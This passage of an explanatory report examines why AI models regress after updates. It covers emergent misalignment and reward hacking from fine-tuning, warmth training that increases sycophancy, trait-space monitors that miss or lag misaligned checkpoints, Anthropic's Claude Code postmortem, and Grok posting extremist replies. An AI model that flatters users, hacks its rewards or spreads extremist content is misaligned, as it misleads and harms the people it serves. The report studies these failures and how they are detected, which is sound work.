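In their controls, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. Secretly adding vulnerabilities to someone's code is malicious, and the model may learn the malice along with the code. Other researchers think the training strengthens a harmful persona already latent in the model, or point to the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the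 cause as an open question.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again become misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with different judges or thresholds. The rate can also be far below 20%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an experiment on nine open models in which training on insecure code raised misalignment from 0.07% to 0.68%.

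Kaplan's experiment shows how easily a test can miss such a change. He trained two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. If this holds for commercial models, a company that cuts a model's thinking time, as OpenAI did in January 2026, could expose a problem that its earlier tests had missed.

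### Warmth and accuracy

Developers are unlikely to train a chatbot on insecure code deliberately, but they often try to make one friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

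The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points on plain questions, by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The abstract gives a figure of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the 7.43-point average for plain questions.

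Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the effect. Warm answers were shorter, but accounting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics also changed little, except in the smallest model, so a review that relied on those tests would have passed most of them.

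The researchers' idea of warmth included validating language, so they were training the models toward something close to agreement. This makes the results on false beliefs less surprising, but it explains less of the extra mistakes on plain medical questions, where the user had offered no opinion to agree with. The trade-off between warmth and accuracy may also depend on the method. When the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it, the losses were smaller and less consistent.

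### Measuring personality inside the model

Developers can also look for a personality shift inside the model during training. When a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a trait such as sycophancy corresponds roughly to a direction in these numbers. To find this direction, researchers average the activations separately for text where the model shows the trait and text where it does not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference between the two averages.

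Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used a related method. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it, and paired each with 30 questions. They scaled the difference between the two average activations to length one, which gave a direction *d*. During training they saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, every ten steps and ran the same 115 neutral prompts through it. If *h*₀ is the average activation before training and *h*ₖ the average at checkpoint *k*, the shift along the trait is:

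shift = (*h*ₖ − *h*₀) · *d*

The result is positive if the model has moved toward the trait and negative if it has moved away.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict misaligned behavior from the seven shifts. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from new datasets, 217 of which were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of their scored answers were misaligned. It missed four dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms. A version that used only the persona vector for "evil" missed eight and raised 64 false alarms. A single vector cannot easily distinguish harmful training from harmless training that also changes the AI model a lot.

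The method gave little advance warning. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavior appeared in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterward in four. It is mainly useful as a quick check for deciding when to run slower behavioral tests. It also needs recalibrating for new circumstances. On one larger model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers recalibrated it. It also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, which matters for updates because a company may be retraining a version that already has a fault.

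### How a company's update differs

These experiments use mostly one kind of example, whereas a company's update mixes many kinds of data and rewards. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples before broad misalignment appeared, so a few bad examples in a large, varied dataset may have little effect. But Kaplan's results suggest that this threshold depends partly on how researchers test the model. And the goblins in OpenAI's models spread from a reward that applied to only one personality.

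Most of the experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, while the Nerdy reward and the user-approval reward in GPT-4o were used in reinforcement learning. Hunter and colleagues' comparison of the two methods is a reason not to apply the experiments' exact numbers to those rewards. Nghiem and colleagues did not test their monitor on reinforcement learning.

Many of the studies used small open models. Betley and colleagues found stronger effects in more capable models, so results from small ones may understate the risk.

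Companies can also correct side effects before release. Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth alone, but a developer can reward warmth and accuracy together. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues found another possible remedy, which was to penalize the model for drifting from a reference persona. The penalty cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

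Finally, most of the experiments follow a model through only one or two rounds of training. The goblin references in OpenAI's models persisted across several releases, and the company's own data pipeline carried them into a model that had never offered the Nerdy personality.

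## Regressions caused by prompts, settings and serving software

The goblins and the flattery both came from training. A company can also make a model behave worse without retraining it, by changing the instructions, settings or software around it. Anthropic did this three times in the spring of 2026 while trying to make its programming tool, Claude Code, faster and less wordy.

Anthropic's April 23, 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces weeks of complaints to these three changes. The changes also affected two related products, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API had none of these problems.

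### A lower default for reasoning effort

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model thinks. More thinking generally improves the result, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed to freeze. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

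In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic had seen this loss and judged it acceptable, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) claims that internal testing caught none of the three problems. The tests could not measure how much users would mind. A small average loss may also include a larger one on difficult tasks, where extra thinking matters most.

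Anthropic explained the change in an in-product dialog box. When users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, the company added a startup notice and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 and later called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff". The old setting had been available all along, so most of the 34 days before the reversal must have gone into deciding to restore it.

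### How the caching bug erased Claude's reasoning

With each message, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, which normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, including its reasons for previous edits. Anthropic stores the processed text temporarily in a cache to avoid processing it again for every message. After a period of inactivity, it clears the cache to make room for other users, and the whole conversation must be processed again when the next message arrives.

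Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described an extreme case of this on the forum Hacker News, according to InfoQ. If someone left a session with 900,000 tokens (short pieces of text) idle for an hour, their next message could use up a significant percentage of their usage limit.

On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning from the next request, then go back to sending the reasoning in full. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead had the API keep only the most recent block of reasoning on every later request.

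Suppose a developer asks Claude to repair a login page. Claude reads several files and concludes that the fault is in a timer, and that it must not change the password code because another program depends on that code. The developer then goes to lunch for 70 minutes.

- **First message after lunch:** Claude Code deletes all but the latest block of reasoning, as designed. Claude edits the timer and produces a new block explaining the edit.
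- **Second message:** Claude Code should now leave the reasoning alone, but it deletes again and keeps only the block about the edit. Everything Claude worked out before lunch is gone, including the reason to avoid the password code.
- **Third message:** The explanation of the timer edit disappears too. Claude can still see that it changed the file but not why, so it may read the same files again or reverse its own work.

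Claude could also lose its reasoning in the middle of a task. If the developer sent a follow-up while Claude was using a tool, the message started a new turn, and Claude Code dropped the reasoning from the turn in progress. As a result, users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. A cache helps only if the earlier part of a request is unchanged, and Claude Code was now altering it with every request. Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses explain why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

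OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives some idea of how far a model's score can fall when the harness discards its reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to infer. The benchmark's official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest moves. The model scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it, the model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output.

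OpenAI changed two settings at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of lost reasoning. The effect is probably also larger in games that reward learning from one move to the next than it would be in most programming tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol thought less before each move when it no longer had to work out the game again. Claude may also have been redoing reasoning it had lost, which would be a second reason why Claude Code's users ran through their allowances.

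### Why tests missed the caching bug

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests (which check the whole program) and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It failed only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a quick automated test is unlikely to include such a pause. A test that simulated the pause would still have missed the bug if it had checked only the first message afterward, which Claude Code handled correctly.

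Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10, which was 15 days after releasing it.

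Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the change was faulty. A useful reviewer must also raise few false alarms on sound code, and the postmortem doesn't report how many this one raises.

### A limit of 25 words

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16. The model tended to write at length, so the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt. The instruction set a 25-word limit on text between tool calls, the steps in which a model runs a command or edits a file. It also limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

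Anthropic had found no regression in several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, four days after adding it.

The evidence against the instruction is weaker than later summaries suggest. InfoQ describes a "3% quality drop", but the figure comes from one of several evaluations, and the more evaluations a company runs, the more likely it is that one score will fall by chance. If a model passes 70% of 500 independent tasks, two runs will typically differ by about three percentage points by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in both models. Removing a sentence was also easy, so Anthropic did not need strong evidence to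 justify it.

Anthropic did not explain how shorter text led to worse code. Perhaps the model uses the text between steps partly as notes on what it has found and what it still has to check. A Reddit user had a similar theory about the prompt's other instructions, and built a script to counteract them. According to InfoQ, this user found that instructions about brevity were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced the reversal. That does not necessarily contradict the company, because the user objected to the wording "short and concise", not the word limits.

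### Why three faults looked like one decline

Each change affected different people at different times. Someone who used the default effort setting and never took long breaks would have noticed a decline from March 4 and a recovery on April 7. A user who had manually set the effort to high and left sessions open overnight would have noticed nothing until March 26. Both faults were active for 12 days. The caching bug continued for another three days after Anthropic restored the effort setting, so some users could reasonably have reported that the fix had not worked.

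Averages can hide a fault like the caching bug. For example, if 5% of sessions included a long break and the success rate in those sessions fell from 80% to 60%, the rate across all sessions would fall only from 80% to 79%. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish users' reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems.

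Some users gathered better evidence than impressions. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become less likely to read files before editing them and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both findings fit a lower effort setting and missing reasoning. But it is impossible to tell from logs of real work alone which layer caused a change, and the work itself may have changed meanwhile. A change in working style also cannot establish Laurenzo's conclusion that Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering", as quoted in LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026).

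Reddit users also complained that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. The postmortem does not discuss this complaint, which remains unresolved. One commenter pointed out that a person at the keyboard can notice a poor answer and correct it, while an automated process may carry the error through several more steps.

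### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to continue the line-by-line ablations, and to restrict instructions written for one model to that model. It had also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. These measures address the word limit, which had passed a narrower set of tests.

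The company promised a broader evaluation, a soak period (time under observation before wider release) and a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. A soak period helps only if people use the product in a way that triggers the fault. The word limit had already gone through weeks of internal testing, so more time with the same tests would probably not have revealed the problem.

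Anthropic also said more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features. This should reveal some faults sooner, but it might not have exposed the caching bug, which was also hard to see in the public build. The remaining promises were a better code reviewer and an X account, @ClaudeDevs, for explaining product decisions. None of these measures would show how much intelligence users would give up for speed, which Anthropic misjudged when it lowered the effort setting.

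### When the serving software fails

Anthropic had published a similar postmortem seven months earlier, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), about the software that runs the weights. It explains that the company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic aims for equivalent results on all three, but each needs its own optimizations, so the same weights can work properly on one kind of chip and produce errors on another.

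Three bugs affecting Claude overlapped in August and early September 2025. The first, introduced on August 5, sent some requests to the wrong servers. The second, a misconfiguration, corrupted the output. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes odd characters and broken code in the answers.

The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for a chip. When a model writes, it gives every possible next token a probability. A step called top-k then keeps only the *k* most probable tokens to choose from. An approximate version of this step saves time, but a compiler error made it unreliable on Google's TPUs. If the right next word is "Paris" and this step drops it, the answer will be wrong even though the model's weights ranked that word first.

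The repairs took more than two weeks. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* (2025) gives the dates:

- **September 2:** Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration.
- **September 4:** It corrected the routing and reversed the compiler problem for Haiku 3.5.
- **September 12:** It reversed the compiler problem for Opus 3.
- **September 16 and 18:** It completed the routing fix on Google's Vertex AI and then on Amazon Bedrock, two cloud services that also sell access to Claude.

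A customer's recovery therefore depended on both the model they used and the company that sold them access. Anthropic's public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on September 17, a day before the last of these fixes.

Users began complaining in early August. According to a 2026 Chinese translation of Anthropic's postmortem, the company had difficulty telling these reports apart from ordinary variation and opened an investigation only when they became more frequent and persistent in late August. Anthropic gave almost the same explanation for its slow start in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that the company was changing its internal processes to prevent a repeat, but scattered complaints evidently remained hard to interpret. In 2026, though, Anthropic could immediately confirm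 that its serving software was unaffected, which narrowed the search.

### OpenAI's thinking-time error

In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time. Anthropic's effort change was similar, but it lowered a default that users could override, whereas OpenAI's cut affected people who had selected Extended to get more thinking. The menu label was still "Extended", so those users could reasonably assume that it meant the same as before.

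OpenAI also deliberately reduced the Standard level slightly on February 3, the day before it restored Extended. The company says that it adjusts these times periodically, based on experiments, and that they are not directly comparable across models. Users who notice faster or shallower answers therefore cannot easily tell whether the cause is a deliberate adjustment or a mistake. OpenAI did not explain in the release note how the error happened or how it was discovered. An automatic check that each level still had its intended value could have caught the error on the first day.

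Outsiders may learn little about an incident while it is under way. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an investigation into GPT-6.1 Sol that covered three parts of its API. The first update in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) gave no cause. The notice does not establish that the model's behavior had regressed, because "degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow or failed requests as well as worse answers.

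### Grok and the deprecated code

Prompt changes can cause more serious failures than forgetfulness. xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to people on the social network X. It posted extremist material twice in 2025, and xAI attributed both incidents to changes made outside training.

In May, Grok answered questions on various subjects with false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. xAI said that an employee had evaded its code-review process to modify the chatbot. The company did not identify the employee or disclose the modification, according to DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok's output included the claim that its system prompt had told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, but this is weak evidence because models can generate false statements about their own instructions.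 Grok appeared normal again the next day. If xAI's explanation is right, better reviewers would not have prevented the incident, because the employee could release a change without review.

The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when xAI made an authorized update to code "upstream" of the Grok bot. Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown* quotes the company's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The fault was active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some of Grok's replies contained Nazi references, sometimes without prompting from users.

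xAI traced the behavior to instructions in deprecated code, which is code that developers have marked as obsolete but not yet removed. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone and language and "reflect that in your response". The second is similar to the "match the user's vibe" line in GPT-4o's old prompt and sounds harmless for a friendly conversation. Applied to a hateful post, it asks for hate in return.

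Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had first said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which put some of the responsibility on users. The two explanations are compatible, because an instruction to copy a user's tone makes a model more compliant, but xAI had supplied that instruction. xAI's statement about the language model is also only partly reassuring, because the unchanged weights still produced the replies, and a model with stronger resistance to extremist content might not have followed the instructions.

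xAI removed the deprecated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt on GitHub, where outsiders can read it. It could not remove the incident from the internet so easily. The company later found that Grok 4, asked for its surname, searched the web because it did not have one and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes this explanation and points to a new line in the prompt telling the model to base its responses on independent analysis. Like the goblins in OpenAI's training data, a model's earlier output had influenced its later answers, this time through web search.

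### How long the corrections took

The table counts from the release of each change to its correction.

| What changed | Models | Time to correction | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort in Claude Code, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 34 days | Users |
| Claude Code caching bug, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 15 days | Users |
| Word limit in Claude Code's system prompt, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 4 days | Anthropic, in tests prompted by complaints |
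| Three Claude serving bugs, 2025 | Several, including Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 | For the routing bug, 30 days to the first fix and 44 to the last | Users |
| Unintended cut to Extended thinking, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 25 days | OpenAI has not said |
| Unauthorized change to Grok, May 2025 | Grok | About a day | Users |
| Deprecated instructions in Grok, July 2025 | Grok | 16 hours | Unclear, but the replies were public |

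The companies corrected the most conspicuous failures fastest. A single extremist post can show that something is wrong, but it takes many sessions to establish that a model has become forgetful. Automated monitoring is also more likely to catch conspicuous failures. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini within a week of release because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags, but a model that forgets why it edited a file would not raise such a flag.

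### Suspicions of deliberate degradation

Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose to save money. One Hacker News commenter thought the company was using "latency" as an excuse to cut the cost of idle sessions. Fortune reported that others felt "gaslit" by the company's initial response, which implied nothing was wrong. Anthropic told Fortune that computing power was a constraint across the industry and that it was expanding its capacity.

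Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. In 2026 it said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders cannot verify either statement, but the caching bug makes deliberate degradation an unlikely explanation. The bug caused more cache misses, which used up users' allowances faster but also increased Anthropic's own processing, so a company secretly trying to save computing power would have little reason to introduce it.

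The suspicion about cost had some basis, however. Anthropic acknowledges in its postmortem that the change to idle sessions was meant to reduce both the cost and the delay of resuming them. With the effort setting, the company knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence in exchange for speed and lower usage. OpenAI also deliberately shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking levels. These decisions are consistent with the denials only if "degrade" excludes deliberately trading quality for speed, and users whose results have become worse may not care about that distinction.

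Disclosure would help users tell the possibilities apart. LeadDev accused Anthropic of degrading Claude Code "silently" for seven weeks. The accusation is unfair in the case of the effort change, which the company had announced in the product, but it fits the other two better. Another Hacker News commenter argued that Anthropic should at least tell users when it changes the system prompt, particularly if it has published benchmark scores obtained with an older one. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, welcomed the detailed postmortem but told LeadDev that what developers most need is to hear, while a problem is happening, that the company is investigating it, even if no one knows the cause yet.

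## Whether regressions concentrate in heavily used, lightly reviewed versions

Most of the documented regressions affected popular products that were already in service. This may be because companies examine a new flagship model closely before launch, then keep changing it with less scrutiny once many people depend on it. If so, regressions should concentrate in heavily used versions that get little review.

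The hypothesis that regressions concentrate in heavily used, lightly reviewed versions can be tested only by comparing regression rates, meaning the share of updates that cause a regression. If it is correct, the rate should be higher for updates to these versions than for other updates. A larger number of incidents in popular models would not confirm it, because popular models also get more updates.

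### Age, use and review

An older version can be heavily or lightly used. GPT-4o was the default in April 2025, when it was 11 months old, but by January 2026 fewer than 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to Roya News' *ChatGPT decides to retire older models*. OpenAI's release notes list no updates to models after they became legacy models, so they can't be used to estimate how often such updates cause regressions.

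How much a model is used depends mainly on whether it is the default. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* reports that people largely ignored ChatGPT's model switcher. The default model also gets the most updates.

Frequent updates can produce a cluster of regressions even if no single update is unusually risky. If each update has the same chance *r* of causing a regression, the chance of at least one regression in *k* updates is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. If *r* is 7%, a model that gets six updates, as GPT-4o did between August 2024 and April 2025, has a 35% chance of at least one regression.

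Review is the hardest of the three variables to measure, because a change can get a lot of review that doesn't check for the relevant fault. GPT-4o's flattering update went through four kinds of review, and Anthropic's caching bug got past several code reviews and automated tests. Neither change was lightly reviewed in the ordinary sense, but in both cases the company had no test that exposed the fault.

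### A dataset from OpenAI's release notes

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain 47 entries from July 18, 2024 to August 18, 2026. Releasebot's copy adds ten more, up to November 24, 2026. The following rules turn these 57 entries into a dataset:

- **New model:** the entry in which a model first appears. GPT-5.3 Instant counts as new although OpenAI headed its entry "Update". An entry that introduces two models counts once.
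- **Update:** a change to the behavior of an existing model that keeps its name. OpenAI does not always disclose whether it retrained the model, so a few of these may really be prompt edits.
- **Settings change:** an announced change to a system prompt or thinking time. The entry of February 4, 2026 describes two separate changes, on January 10 and February 3, and counts as two.
- **Failure:** a change that OpenAI later reversed, or whose unintended effect it repaired, according to the notes. A later improvement in style does not make the earlier version a failure.
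- **Exclusions:** 19 entries, including retirements, revisions of the Model Spec, new product features, repeated announcements and the notice that OpenAI had reversed the April 2025 update.

These rules leave 39 changes:

| Kind of change | Number | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 21 | 0 | 0% | 0–16% |
| Update to an existing model | 14 | 2 | 14% | 2–43% |
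| Settings change | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1–81% |

Each interval gives the range of underlying failure rates reasonably compatible with its count, assuming that the changes succeed or fail independently. The intervals are wide because the counts are small.

Six of the 14 updates were to GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and Advanced Voice had one each, and the other five were to later default models, from GPT-5 Instant to GPT-6. The failures were the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, an o4-mini update that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025, and the accidental cut to GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time.

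All three failures involved models already in service, which fits the hypothesis, but chance could also have produced this pattern. If three failures were distributed at random among the 39 changes, all three would be among the 18 updates and settings changes about 9% of the time.

### Failures that brought changes into the record

Selection bias is a more serious problem for this comparison than its small size. Two of the three failures appear in the notes only because OpenAI reversed them. It disclosed the o4-mini update, which was meant to improve the length of answers, only when it withdrew the update, and it disclosed January's cut in thinking time only when it restored the Extended setting. If OpenAI made other unannounced changes that caused no trouble, they are missing from the dataset, and the failure rate looks too high.

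The apparent difference between launches and later changes almost disappears in a fairer count, which includes only changes that OpenAI announced when it made them, whatever happened afterward. This count includes 13 updates and two settings changes. One of those 15 failed, so the failure rate falls to 7%, with an interval from 0.2% to 32%. There are still no failures among the 21 new models, but a single failure placed at random among all 36 changes would fall on an update or settings change 42% of the time.

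The *Model Release Notes* also omit some changes that OpenAI announced elsewhere. OpenAI's separate *ChatGPT release notes* describe updates to GPT-5.5 Instant on June 24, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol on August 6 and GPT-6 Pro on October 16. The *Model Release Notes* omit these three, along with the August 2025 update that made GPT-5 warmer. Adding these four to the original 14 updates lowers the failure rate from 14% to 11%. The count of new models is also incomplete because the notes leave out the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant.

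### Use and age in the same data

In the full dataset, OpenAI's changes through updates and settings failed less often on the default model than on other models, the opposite of what we would expect if high use made updates riskier. The default model had one failure in 13 changes (8%), and other models had two in five (40%).

The evidence doesn't establish that less popular models are riskier. OpenAI disclosed the two failures outside the default only because it undid them. Even without that bias, two or more of three randomly distributed failures would fall among the five changes outside the default about 17% of the time.

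Age does no better as an explanation:

| Failure | Age of the model | Users | Known review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 11 months | The default for ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users | Four kinds, none with a specific test for sycophancy |
| o4-mini, around June 1, 2025 | About six weeks | People who selected it, number undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking, January 2026 | 30 days | People who selected Extended, number undisclosed | Undisclosed |

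Two of the three models were less than two months old. Only GPT-4o was a mature, heavily used version, and it is the only one whose review OpenAI has described in detail. The notes are therefore not enough to test whether regressions concentrate in lightly reviewed versions.

More years of release notes would not help much. Researchers would need about 430 changes in each group to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 10% one by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). OpenAI's notes list 14 updates in 28 months, or six a year, so collecting 430 would take about 70 years.

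### More users find more faults

Popular models would produce more known regressions even if every update were equally risky, because more people are in a position to notice a fault. Suppose each user has a chance *p* of encountering a fault and reporting it. If *n* people use the model and report independently, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of reporting a particular fault. With 5,000 users, the chance of at least one report is 0.5%. With 500,000 users it is 39%, and with 500 million it is nearly 100%, with about 500 reports expected. The fault is equally common in all three cases, but a company might investigate it in a default model and never hear of it in a legacy model with few users.

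One report is rarely enough to start an investigation. If a company investigated only after 20 reports, a fault in a model with 500,000 users would have to be 40 times as common as the one in this example to produce that many on average.

Users' reports are not fully independent. When a screenshot spreads on social media, other people start looking for the same fault, which further increases the share of reports about popular models. But people who have deliberately chosen a legacy model may know its habits well and complain readily. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because some Plus and Pro users wanted more time to move their work and preferred its warmer style. So *p* may be higher for a legacy model, though it would have to be much higher to make up for the smaller number of users.

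Obvious faults, such as absurd praise, also draw more reports than slight declines in accuracy. Counts of public complaints therefore overstate both the share of regressions that are obvious and the share that affect popular models.

### What companies choose to disclose

A fault enters the public record only if someone discloses it. Nearly all the detailed cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published postmortems. A company that published none could have as many regressions and appear to have fewer. Companies also have more reason to explain a failure that millions of people noticed than one that staff found and fixed quietly, so postmortems overrepresent failures in popular products.

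Even a company that publishes regularly may not label a correction as one. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 after finding that it was the source of the spread of goblins in its models' answers. In its March 17 release note, however, OpenAI said the purpose was to "simplify options and improve response quality". A researcher relying on the release notes would have counted the retirement as a product change.

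Reversals are also an imperfect measure of regressions, because a company may know about a fault and keep the update anyway. The dataset counts the March 2025 update to GPT-4o as a success because OpenAI never withdrew it, even though the Times account describes that version as sycophantic too.

### Launches that needed correcting and updates that did not

The count of zero failures among new models depends on a narrow definition of failure. OpenAI often adjusts a new model within a few weeks. It launched GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, promising better conversational flow, and updated it 13 days later to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". It launched GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5, promising "tighter, more direct answers", and updated it 23 days later to reduce overly long or bullet-heavy responses.

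GPT-6 followed the same pattern, though its fault, overly flattering language, was more familiar. OpenAI began releasing the model to Free and Go users on October 8, 2026, and three weeks later gave them an update to reduce the flattery. By then the company had been testing new models for sycophancy for more than a year, but the testing did not keep the fault out of this launch.

The release notes do not compare these faults with those of the previous models, so the corrections do not prove that the launches were regressions. But the corrections do show how much the result depends on the definition of failure. If a launch counted as a failure whenever OpenAI soon had to correct a noticeable fault in the model, GPT-5 would qualify for its formality, GPT-5.3 Instant for its teasers and GPT-5.4 for its goblins. That would be three failures among the 21 new models in the dataset, or 14%, the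 same as the original rate for updates. The same rule would add the sycophantic March 2025 version of GPT-4o to the failed updates, making three of 14, or 21%. With so few cases, the difference between 14% and 21% means very little.

Other updates to heavily used models caused no known trouble. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on June 24, 2026, less than four weeks after the previous update, it called the model its most used in ChatGPT. The notes record no reversal of either update before OpenAI retired the model in October. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, which changed how the model responded to people in distress, and the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol also stayed in place. Those last two updates came with safety reports, but two successes are too few to show that the extra review helped.

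OpenAI's announcement of the August update also shows how little outsiders can learn from a successful release. On prompts about finance, medicine and law, the updated model gave answers containing a factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, but the announcement does not report negative flips, which are prompts the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong.

### A study without users

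An experiment can avoid the problems of detection and publication by giving every version the same test. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) did this with successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Each model graded how relevant passages were to search queries on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. They kept the prompts the same throughout, as a developer would when changing only the model name.

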